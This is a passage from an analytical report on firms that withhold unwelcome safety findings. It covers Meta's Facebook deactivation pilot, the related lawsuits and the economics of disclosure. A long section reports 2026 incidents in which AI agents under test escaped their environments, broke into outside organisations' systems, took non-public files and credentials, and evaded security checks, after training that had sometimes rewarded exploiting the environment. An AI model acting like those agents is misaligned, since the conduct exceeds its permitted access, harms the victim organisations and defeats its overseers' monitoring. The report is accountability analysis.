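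Companies run pilots to find problems before they pay for a full trial. If Meta's researchers tried to separate the effect of Facebook from the effect of participants' expectations and could not, it made sense to stop. Publishing the result could also have misled people.

But Stone's description fits another explanation equally well. People who feel worse because of Facebook have probably noticed, so they would believe it was bad for them. They would also benefit most from stopping. Their beliefs would then result from the harm rather than cause the improvement. Researchers could test this by telling some randomly chosen participants that a break usually helps, telling the others nothing, and checking whether the first group improved more.

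The timing also counts against Meta. Participants in any experiment of this kind know they have stopped, so the researchers could have foreseen the problem in 2019, when they praised their own design. The difference by September 2020 was that they had a result. If the participants had missed Facebook and felt worse, Meta might have worried less about the method. The best evidence for Meta's account would be a plan, written before the pilot, that explained what the pilot had to show.

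### The published experiments

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019). They compared 580 people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections with 1,081 others. The people who stopped spent more time with family and friends, watched more television and reported greater well-being. They also kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended, which is harder to explain as an attempt to say what they thought researchers wanted to hear.

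Meta worked with outside academics on the largest relevant research, which took place before the 2020 presidential election, in the same autumn as Meta's pilot slides. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared participants who deactivated Facebook for six weeks with a group who deactivated it for only the first week. The six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. A parallel experiment with Instagram found an improvement of 0.041 standard deviations.

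These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, and that neither app had a detectable effect on anxiety by itself. Averaged across both apps and all three emotions, the effect was 0.038 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to 3.8 per cent of people raising their answer about how frequently they feel happy to "often". An average cannot show whether most people feel very slightly better without the apps or a few feel much better.

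The election study only partly addresses Meta's reply. Both groups agreed to stop using Facebook for a while, so people who dislike it should have been equally common in each. But the comparison group knew that they had gone back to it, so expectations could still have affected the answers. The result is also hard to compare with the pilot's, because the election study measured the effect of five extra weeks away from Facebook, whereas Meta's researchers had measured the first week.

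In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram improvement came mainly from women under 25. Press coverage of the leaked documents about Instagram and teenage girls cannot have shaped these women's expectations in 2020, because it began in September 2021. This is some evidence for a real effect. However, subgroup analyses often turn up patterns by chance, and the overall Instagram result was itself uncertain.

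The small size of the effects gives Meta a better argument. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid people to give up AI chatbots and recruited 625 participants to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so a similar trial would need 25 times as many people, or more than 15,000, to detect an effect of 0.06. Pilots are rarely that large. If Meta's pilot was small, as most are, and still found clear improvements on four measures, either the first week away does far more good than later weeks, or something such as participants' expectations made the improvements look bigger than they were.

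The published experiments therefore support the direction of Meta's result but not necessarily its size. They are a reason to distrust the pilot, but a poor reason for Meta to have cancelled the month-long trial, which would have been better evidence.

### What outsiders could already have known

The economists released their paper on the 2018 experiment in January 2019, before Meta's researchers had designed Project Mercury. A year later, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) cited four recent studies of taking a break from Facebook and described their findings as largely in agreement. Anyone following this research in September 2020 would have expected the pilot's result. More studies have appeared since. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues that, according to its title,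 found that Facebook "reduces well-being".

Meta's staff may have relied on the outside research. In December 2020 a Meta data scientist cited an experiment in which a one-month break from Facebook improved well-being. That description matches the economists' four-week experiment, not Meta's one-week pilot, though the school districts' lawyers present it as part of Meta's internal knowledge.

The pilot would still have given outsiders new evidence, because Meta would have found its own experiment harder to dismiss than a university's. Liggett's mouse tests were also new evidence of this kind, even though they confirmed an experiment that Wynder had already published.

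### What the courts decided in 2026

Meta had a bad year in court, but none of the outcomes below decided whether it had concealed Project Mercury.

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, the jurors relied heavily on internal documents and research, most of them from Meta. A company can be negligent without hiding anything, so the verdict is stronger evidence that Meta knew about problems and failed to fix them than that it kept them secret.

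The case closest to concealment was the one 29 states brought in federal court, accusing Meta of misleading the public about harms to young users that it knew about. Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favour without a trial, and in June she refused. Her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) deals with several denials that Meta's platforms are addictive. In 2021, for example, the head of Instagram told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested they were.

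Meta argued that such denials could not be false, because the standard medical manuals do not list social media addiction as a disorder. The judge disagreed, writing that people could reasonably take the denials to mean that Meta had not designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, and that a jury could find that claim untrue. But she did not decide whether any particular statement was deceptive. The states had offered more than a hundred, and neither side had told her exactly which ones the case rested on.

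No jury answered the question either, because Meta agreed on 26 August to settle for $17 billion, ending the trial before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Other reports put the total at $17.1 billion or $18 billion. Meta had disclosed in July that four of the states wanted up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. A company facing that sum might settle even if it expected to win, so the payment is weak evidence of guilt.

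New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, won two cases against Meta. In one, a court ordered the company to pay $942 million after the state accused it of enabling the sexual exploitation of young people and harm to their mental health. In the other, a judge ordered it in October to pay $25 billion for deceiving users, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Meta plans to appeal the $25 billion ruling.

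The $25 billion judgment against Facebook concerned privacy, not buried research, though the judge wrote that the company's deception was intentional (Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The case arose from a personality quiz that harvested data from about 87 million profiles. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica bought the data. The jury found Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy, but found that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, as Schuettler (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*.

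### Stopping, not publishing and denying

People who accuse Meta of burying the study usually don't distinguish between its decision to stop the research, its decision not to publish the pilot, and its later public statements. Each needs its own answers to the five questions.

Meta stopped the research after a pilot found a possible harm. The researchers knew about the result by September 2020, and Clegg knew enough to doubt the official explanation for it. If executives stopped because they feared what a better study would find, this was strategic ignorance. The main evidence for that is the timing and the fact that Meta did not redesign the study. The main evidence against it is that Meta took part that autumn in the election study, a larger and longer version of the same experiment. Meta may have felt unable to withdraw from a project with outside academics, but a company determined not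 to learn the answer would probably not have joined one. The decision to stop looks doubtful, although the stated reason seems respectable, and the documents that have come to light cannot show whether that reason was the real one.

Not publishing comes closer to concealment, because Meta kept to itself a finding that some users would have wanted to know. But companies often leave pilots unpublished, and this one may have exaggerated the benefit of stopping. Meta could have published it with a warning about expectations. It may not have done so partly because it was generally reluctant to let outsiders see its research. At a trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst told jurors that the company should keep its user research private because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He had a famous leak in mind, so his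 testimony explains Meta's later attitude better than its decision in 2020.

University economists, who had no Facebook business to protect, published their result about two months after their experiment ended. They also build their careers on publishing, so comparing them with Meta is an imperfect test of how commercial interest affects disclosure. But Meta earns nearly all its money by showing advertisements to people who use its apps, and few companies with that business would publicize the benefits of leaving.

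Silence alone is rarely fraud under American law, as the Liggett case showed, so the company's public statements matter most. In December 2020 the Senate asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. The company answered "No" to both. The districts' lawyers call these answers lies and cite the pilot as proof. The pilot is weak evidence for that claim, because the lawyers' account does not indicate that the participants were teenagers or show that whoever wrote the answers had seen the pilot.

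Meta's other research is more damaging. A 2019 survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 found that one in five thought the app made them feel worse about themselves, and according to the same internal document, young people openly blamed it for their increased anxiety and depression. Neither finding shows how depression varies with use, but the senators had asked only whether Facebook could find a correlation, which is much easier than proving a cause. Facebook kept records of how much people used its apps and could survey the same people about their moods, so it was surely able to look for a correlation.

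The lawyers' strongest example of a misleading statement concerns a different study. Meta published 3.1 per cent as an "upper bound" on the share of American Facebook users who had a problem with their use, apparently in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019). Internally, researchers had told Zuckerberg that 3.1 per cent had a severe problem and another 55 per cent a mild one. The paper may have counted only people who reported both a lack of control and harm to their lives. That would make the 3.1 per cent figure honest, but calling it an upper bound would still be hard to justify. The same year, Meta's researchers revised their questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5 per cent. According to the districts' lawyers, Meta has never published that figure.

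## Four AI developers and the break-ins by their agents in 2026

Meta stopped its Facebook study in 2020, and outsiders first heard of it five years later. In 2026, Meta and three other AI developers had more urgent news to disclose. During tests, their AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had entered the computer systems of real organisations. The owners needed to know quickly in case they had damage to repair or a weakness to fix.

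In June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines took non-public files from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Meta's models also got into outside organisations' systems.

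Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran the Google test. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at the other three developers.

| Developer and victim | Event | Developer learned | Victim heard from developer | Public heard | Who spoke first | Stated reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
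| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warnings in May and June | By 21 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Its review was still under way |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | It wanted more facts first |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By late July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | None reported |
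| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Unclear | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | The model did no harm and stopped by itself |
| Meta: outside organisations | Unclear | Probably by late July | Unclear | Before 18 September | Meta | None reported |

Most of the dates on which developers learned of a break-in come from the developers themselves or from Irregular, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Meta's row is mostly guesswork. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* lists Meta among the developers that had disclosed break-ins before Google did, but gives no dates. Irregular says it notified "all relevant labs" in late July, which presumably included Meta.

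Anthropic comes out of the comparison best. It disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, and nobody had forced it to. But the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the disclosure came nine days after OpenAI had admitted to a much larger attack, when Anthropic's news was bound to attract less attention than it would have in June.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

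Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The ten days in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* are counted from the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out what had happened on 20 July, about a day before it came forward.

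The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, citing the technical report, that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet from an environment meant to keep them off it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

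OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. That is a reasonable defence for the person on call in June, who could not know what would happen in July. It is weaker for the team in May, which had seen models on the open internet and did not need to predict anything. Staff had the facts but misjudged what they meant, so this looks like organisational blindness.

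OpenAI also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, so the disclosure is evidence against concealment. But OpenAI was under pressure to publish. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in July the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, saying OpenAI was still investigating.

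OpenAI also chose what outsiders would examine. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The decisions made in May and June fall outside those dates, so OpenAI's account of them is the only one.

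### Google's case for saying nothing

After the news about Hugging Face, Irregular told Google in late July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems two months earlier. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to The Tribune, but made no public statement. The Wall Street Journal then asked about the break-ins, and Google confirmed them on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice.

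Google argued that it had not needed to disclose the break-ins, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's system. For the same reason, Google did not regard them as misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems.

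Google's argument is partly sound, because disclosure matters most to people who can act on it, and Google says it told the three companies. If they had time to fix their systems, a press release would have added little to their safety and might have drawn unwelcome attention to businesses that had done nothing wrong. Firms often tell a customer about a small security problem without telling the newspapers. But Google does not say when it told the three companies, and its argument is much weaker if that was in September.

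The comparison with a bug bounty is poor, because a company that runs one invites people to test its systems and sets the rules, and these three companies had invited nobody. The claim that no harm was done comes from the company responsible. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece about the similar break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, compares them to a burglary in which the intruder only leaves muddy footprints and flicks through a book. Most householders would still want such a burglary reported to the police.

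Gemini also stopped only once it was inside. Google says the model withdrew because it recognised a real company, but this claim about the model's reasoning depends on records held by Google and Irregular. If it is true, it is among the more reassuring results of the year, since OpenAI's agents did not withdraw from Hugging Face, and other researchers would have wanted to study it. Companies normally publish good news of this kind. Google probably kept quiet because it expected the headlines to be about a hack, as they were.

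Google benefited from its silence in those seven weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, and Hindustan Times reports that the break-ins had prompted him. Legislators and journalists were debating the behaviour of other companies' agents without knowing that Gemini had done something similar. Google may not have intended to mislead them. It had withheld a chatbot from the public for years for fear of embarrassment, and the same fear would have discouraged it from announcing that its model had broken into three companies.

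Anthropic is the closest comparison to Google. It too had three break-ins to report, and it published them within days of Irregular notifying the laboratories. It had more to gain from candour than Google did, because it promotes itself as the safety-conscious developer. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, also contrasts Google with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says disclosed their attacks voluntarily. That is a little generous to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI admitted responsibility.

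Google withheld news of the break-ins from the public, including its customers and the people then arguing about how to regulate AI. It did so deliberately and has defended the decision, so neglect does not explain it. By the definition used for the other cases, Google did not conceal the break-ins from the victims or, apparently, from the federal government. Calling its silence toward the public concealment would require evidence that some of the people who were not told would have acted on the news.

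### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, still 18 June in California. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The messages are useful because most of their writers were dealing with the problem at the time rather than defending themselves afterwards.

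OpenAI did not notice the breach for nearly two months. After the Hugging Face attack, it began searching the records of billions of earlier training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented what happened at Medicare. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for members of the public to report security problems.

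Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which summarises reporting by Guardian Australia, nobody raised the breach at that meeting. The article also says that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email, and that staff checked the final version.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and said the way it gave notice was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

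### Whether OpenAI needed more facts

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He added that it had since learned to notify people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The explanation has some merit, because a company that alerted others to every odd entry in its logs would waste a lot of their time. OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes of data, and the company has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Some of the findings were ambiguous. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of activity on three other Australian government websites. On one, the agents had apparently downloaded only public material, and on another, OpenAI could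 not tell whether outsiders were meant to have access to the information.

The Medicare case did not have that ambiguity, because OpenAI's own review had found that an agent had got into a non-public part of the portal. Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to work out the rest, since it had its own records and knew what was on the portal. An early warning would have helped both organisations find out what had happened.

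Waiting also left the government portal exposed. For 29 days OpenAI knew of a weakness that the government did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That makes the delay worse, because nobody else was likely to report the breach.

The extra time did not produce a correct account, either. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). When it apologized 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The review may have found more in between, in which case the email OpenAI sent a month late still contained only partial information.

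Kwon also mentioned the novelty of the situation. By August it was not so new to OpenAI, which had just faced weeks of criticism over Hugging Face. In that case it had come forward about a day after finding out that its agents were responsible, but Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it, had told law enforcement and had published an account. OpenAI was slower to come forward about Services Australia, which knew nothing of the break-in. The difference could reflect the size of the Hugging Face attack, which would have had the attention of everyone senior at OpenAI. It is also what one would expect if OpenAI came forward faster when it feared exposure.

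OpenAI used a public inbox, which is the normal place to report a weakness in somebody else's system, but OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion. It described the problem to Services Australia as a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but made the message resemble the other tips in the inbox. OpenAI had offices and lawyers, and its chief executive had just met the deputy prime minister, so it could easily have telephoned someone.

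The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that OpenAI sent the email, since it could probably have kept the breach secret for ever. But a company that wanted to be able to say it had given notice, without attracting attention, might have sent much the same email to the same address. Neglect seems more likely. OpenAI had dozens of organisations to notify and no established way of doing it, and it seems to have treated the breach as routine security business. The important unknown is whether anyone had told Altman about the breach before 1 September. If he knew and chose not to mention it to Marles, that was concealment, at least for nine days. If his security team had not told him, the fault lay in how the company passed on bad news.

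Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such a promise is easy to make about a rival's mistake, and nobody can test it because Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

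### Delays in Canberra

The Australian government was also slow, though its delays were much shorter than OpenAI's. The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, but the cybersecurity team at Services Australia did not see it until its "daily sweep" of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. A daily check should have found it within 24 hours, so either staff missed it on Thursday or the checks were more than a day apart.

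On Monday, after the weekend, the team began testing whether the reported weakness was real, and the agency's head of cybersecurity gave other technology executives an "initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. The team confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were informed nine days after OpenAI's email. The government announced the breach about four days later.

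OpenAI was partly to blame for this. Staff who receive a report of a possible weakness in an old statistics website will reasonably check it before they alert a minister. They would probably have acted differently if OpenAI had said in the first line of its email that an American company's AI agent had broken in. But the email did state that an OpenAI model had got in without an account or password, and it offered a briefing, so someone could have recognised on the Friday that this was not an ordinary tip.

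The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The government had political reasons to control the timing, but it also had good ones, because publicising a weakness before engineers have fixed it invites others to exploit it. Like OpenAI, its officials wanted more facts before they spoke, but their delay did not keep the portal's owner from knowing about the problem.

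When the government did speak, it played the incident down. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agents' activity on the three other websites as apparently normal, involving only public information. But a few days later, OpenAI described agents retrieving settings and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and trying and failing to bypass access controls at the national health statistics institute.

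### What the law required

Data breach laws usually require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. That works badly when the intruder is a legitimate company that knows what happened and the victim has not noticed. California, New York and the European Union have written rules for AI developers, and Australia is considering some.

| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline |
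|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State regulators | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| Australian proposals | Perhaps 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |

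California's law covers only a "critical safety incident". Most of the kinds it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and none of the 2026 break-ins caused any of these. But the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. The Hugging Face attack may qualify, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at OpenAI as well as at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty.

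OpenAI could argue that evading a security check is not deceiving a developer, or that the attack did not raise the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. If the law did apply, and OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. The law almost certainly did not require reports on the Medicare and Google break-ins.

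New York's law could not have applied to any of these events, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul's office described the reporting deadline as 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that wants more facts could argue that it has not yet determined this, so the length of the deadline may matter less than when it starts.

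The European duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Next Web points out that it begins when a company puts a model on the market, whereas OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was the primary driver of the Hugging Face attack. The word "primary" suggests that other models took part, and if OpenAI was already selling one of them in Europe, it is less clear that the company was exempt. Google has said only that the version of Gemini involved in its break-ins was not the latest, so it may well have been on sale. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. If Google is right that nobody suffered any damage, it did not have to report the break-ins.

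Europe's voluntary code of practice for these models is stricter about timing, with a first report due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined.

None of these rules clearly required a developer to report any of the break-ins, though California's may have covered the one involving Hugging Face. If the deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California, both before Altman met Marles. But the reports would have gone to officials in Albany or Sacramento, who would not have been obliged to tell Services Australia. The rules also do not require developers to announce incidents publicly, so Google could have stayed silent without breaking any of them.

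Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Meanwhile, American states have turned to their existing powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

Australia had no reporting rule for AI developers when OpenAI found the breach. Its government is considering one, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes two further ideas, a dedicated AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences, with 2027 as the target. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to define carelessness and how to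 enforce the law against a company abroad. A government taskforce is separately considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime under existing law.

A developer that must report break-ins, and may face prosecution for them, has a reason not to look for them. Wagner made the same point about chemical manufacturers, who could end up supplying the plaintiff's evidence. OpenAI says its review costs more than $500,000 a day, and without it nobody might have known about the Medicare break-in. Australia could reduce the problem by punishing late reports more heavily than prompt ones, or by requiring developers to search their records. OpenAI is searching back to November 2025, a date it chose itself.

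## Which explanation best fits a dominant AI developer with an unwelcome safety result

The break-ins of 2026 are the last of the eight cases. The table below gives short answers to the five questions for each.

| Case | What did the firm find or invent? | Who knew, and when? | What did it decide, and why? | What did it keep, and from whom? | Would a firm without the old business have differed? |
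|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | A crude digital camera in 1975, a much better one in 1989 | Managers by 1976; marketing staff in 1989 | Patented the first, which was not ready to sell; refused to sell the second, reportedly to protect film | Little: the 1975 design was public from 1978 | Not in 1975; probably in 1989 |
| Liggett | Tar that gave mice cancer, and a cigarette that gave them fewer tumours | Researchers from the 1950s; its general counsel by 1977 | Denied that the tests mattered and dropped the cigarette, for fear of lawsuits | A scientific paper and its lawyers' opinion, from smokers and courts | Yes |
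| Questcor | A cheaper version of its main drug, not yet approved in America | Senior managers from 2006 | Bought the drug and did little with it, allegedly to protect sales | The American rights, from companies that wanted them | Yes: three had plans to sell it |
| Seagate | A smaller disk drive | Engineers and executives in 1985 | Cancelled it, because its main customers wanted more capacity | Nothing | Yes: Conner sold one |
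| Google | A chatbot | Executives by 2020 | Refused to release it, mainly for fear of what it would say | The chatbot, but not its existence, from the public | Yes: OpenAI released one |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | A vague worry about a new version | Some testers, before the launch in April 2025 | Launched it, because trial users liked it | The testers' doubts, from the public, for about a week | Probably not |
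| Meta | Signs that a week without Facebook made people feel better | Researchers and one executive by September 2020 | Stopped the study, citing a flawed method | The result, from users and outside researchers | Yes: university economists published theirs |
| Four AI developers | Break-ins by their agents | Security staff, mostly by July or August 2026 | Told people at very different speeds, citing missing facts or lack of harm | OpenAI's Medicare breach, from the portal's owner for 29 days; Google's break-ins, from the public for seven weeks | Unclear |

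In most of these cases, the people who understood the discovery best did not decide whether to use or publish it. Sasson could not put his camera on sale, Mold could not publish his paper, and De Freitas had no authority to launch his chatbot. Questcor is an exception, because the managers who saw that Synacthen could hurt their sales also made the decision to buy it.

The cases differ in whether anyone else could make up for the firm's decision. When Kodak, Seagate and Google each left an invention unsold for a time, competitors sold something similar. But no competitor could have told Facebook's users about Meta's pilot or warned Services Australia about its portal, because no competitor knew. Competition therefore does little when a firm keeps quiet about a finding, such as an unwelcome safety result.

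The companies also differ in how long they stayed silent. Liggett's papers became public after decades and Facebook's pilot after five years, whereas OpenAI described its testers' doubts within about a week. AI developers look good by comparison, but their industry is young, and any secrets they end up keeping for decades would not have come out yet.

### How silence can give a bad result away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller usually gains nothing by hiding bad news about its product, because buyers will notice its silence and assume the worst.

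Suppose three AI developers have each tested a chatbot for some danger, and one result is good, one middling and one bad. Customers who knew the results would pay 90 for the chatbot with the good result, 60 for the middling one and 30 for the bad one. They know that every developer has tested and that there is one result of each kind, but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish its result or say nothing, but cannot fake it.

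If all three say nothing, customers will pay the average, 60. The developer with the good result can get 90 by publishing, so it publishes. Customers then know that the two silent developers have the middling and bad results, and they will pay only 45. The developer with the middling result now publishes too, to get 60. Customers can then work out that the last silent developer has the bad result, so they pay it 30, the same as if it had published.

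The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if buyers are unsure whether the seller has any news. Suppose three more developers have never tested their chatbots and cannot prove that they haven't. An untested chatbot is worth 60 on average.

| Who is still silent | What customers pay a silent developer if all have tested | What they pay if half have not tested |
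|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone except the developer with the good result | 45 | 54 |
| Everyone except those with the good and middling results | 30 | 52.5 |

The developer with the bad result now gets 52.5 instead of 30, because customers cannot tell it from the three that have nothing to report. Those three lose a little, since customers suspect them as well. Hiding a bad result helps less as testing becomes more common. If 27 out of 30 developers had tested, with the results evenly divided, customers would pay a silent developer only 37.5.

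Requiring developers to publish their test results can discourage testing, as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in a 2012 article. Under a duty that everyone obeys, a developer that tests will get 90, 60 or 30, an average of 60. One that does not test also gets 60, because customers know that nobody is hiding anything. Testing costs money and adds no revenue on average, so a developer that cared only about sales would not do it. Without the duty, a developer in the half-tested market gets 90, 60 or 52.5 if it tests, an average of 67.5, and 52.5 if it does not. It would therefore pay up to 15 for the test, partly because it could hide a bad result.

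Polinsky and Shavell's analysis allows that a duty to disclose can be worthwhile, because customers are better off seeing results that firms already have. They also found that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. The example also leaves out other reasons for developers to test, such as finding a fault in time to fix it. A law could require testing as well as disclosure, but only for dangers that legislators had thought of, and few would have thought of flattery before April 2025.

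### What outsiders can find out about an AI model

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning works best for tests that outsiders expect. AI developers usually publish a system card with each major model that describes its safety tests, and readers would notice if the part on hacking were missing. Dye's exception applies to studies that nobody outside the company has heard of, such as Meta's pilot or OpenAI's internal document on relationship advice.

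Anyone can test a released model, so a developer has little to gain by hiding a fault that users will find themselves. ChatGPT's users complained about GPT-4o's flattery at once. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and OpenAI said one was the main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders also cannot see how a released model affects people over months, because only the company has records of who came back and what they talked about.

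Staff who change jobs take what they know with them. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Former employees have also supplied much of the public criticism of AI developers. These critics are not a fair sample, because people who were happy with their employer seldom write publicly about leaving, and the critics can rarely produce documents. But a company with hundreds of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere should expect its worst results to get out eventually.

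An alarming result can be welcome. If a test finds that a model is good at hacking, regulators will worry, but customers and investors may conclude that it is powerful. A finding that a chatbot worsens people's relationships has no such advantage. Maury Shenk, who runs a company that works on AI alignment, said in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive" to call language models dangerous, because it presents itself as the company best able to control them.

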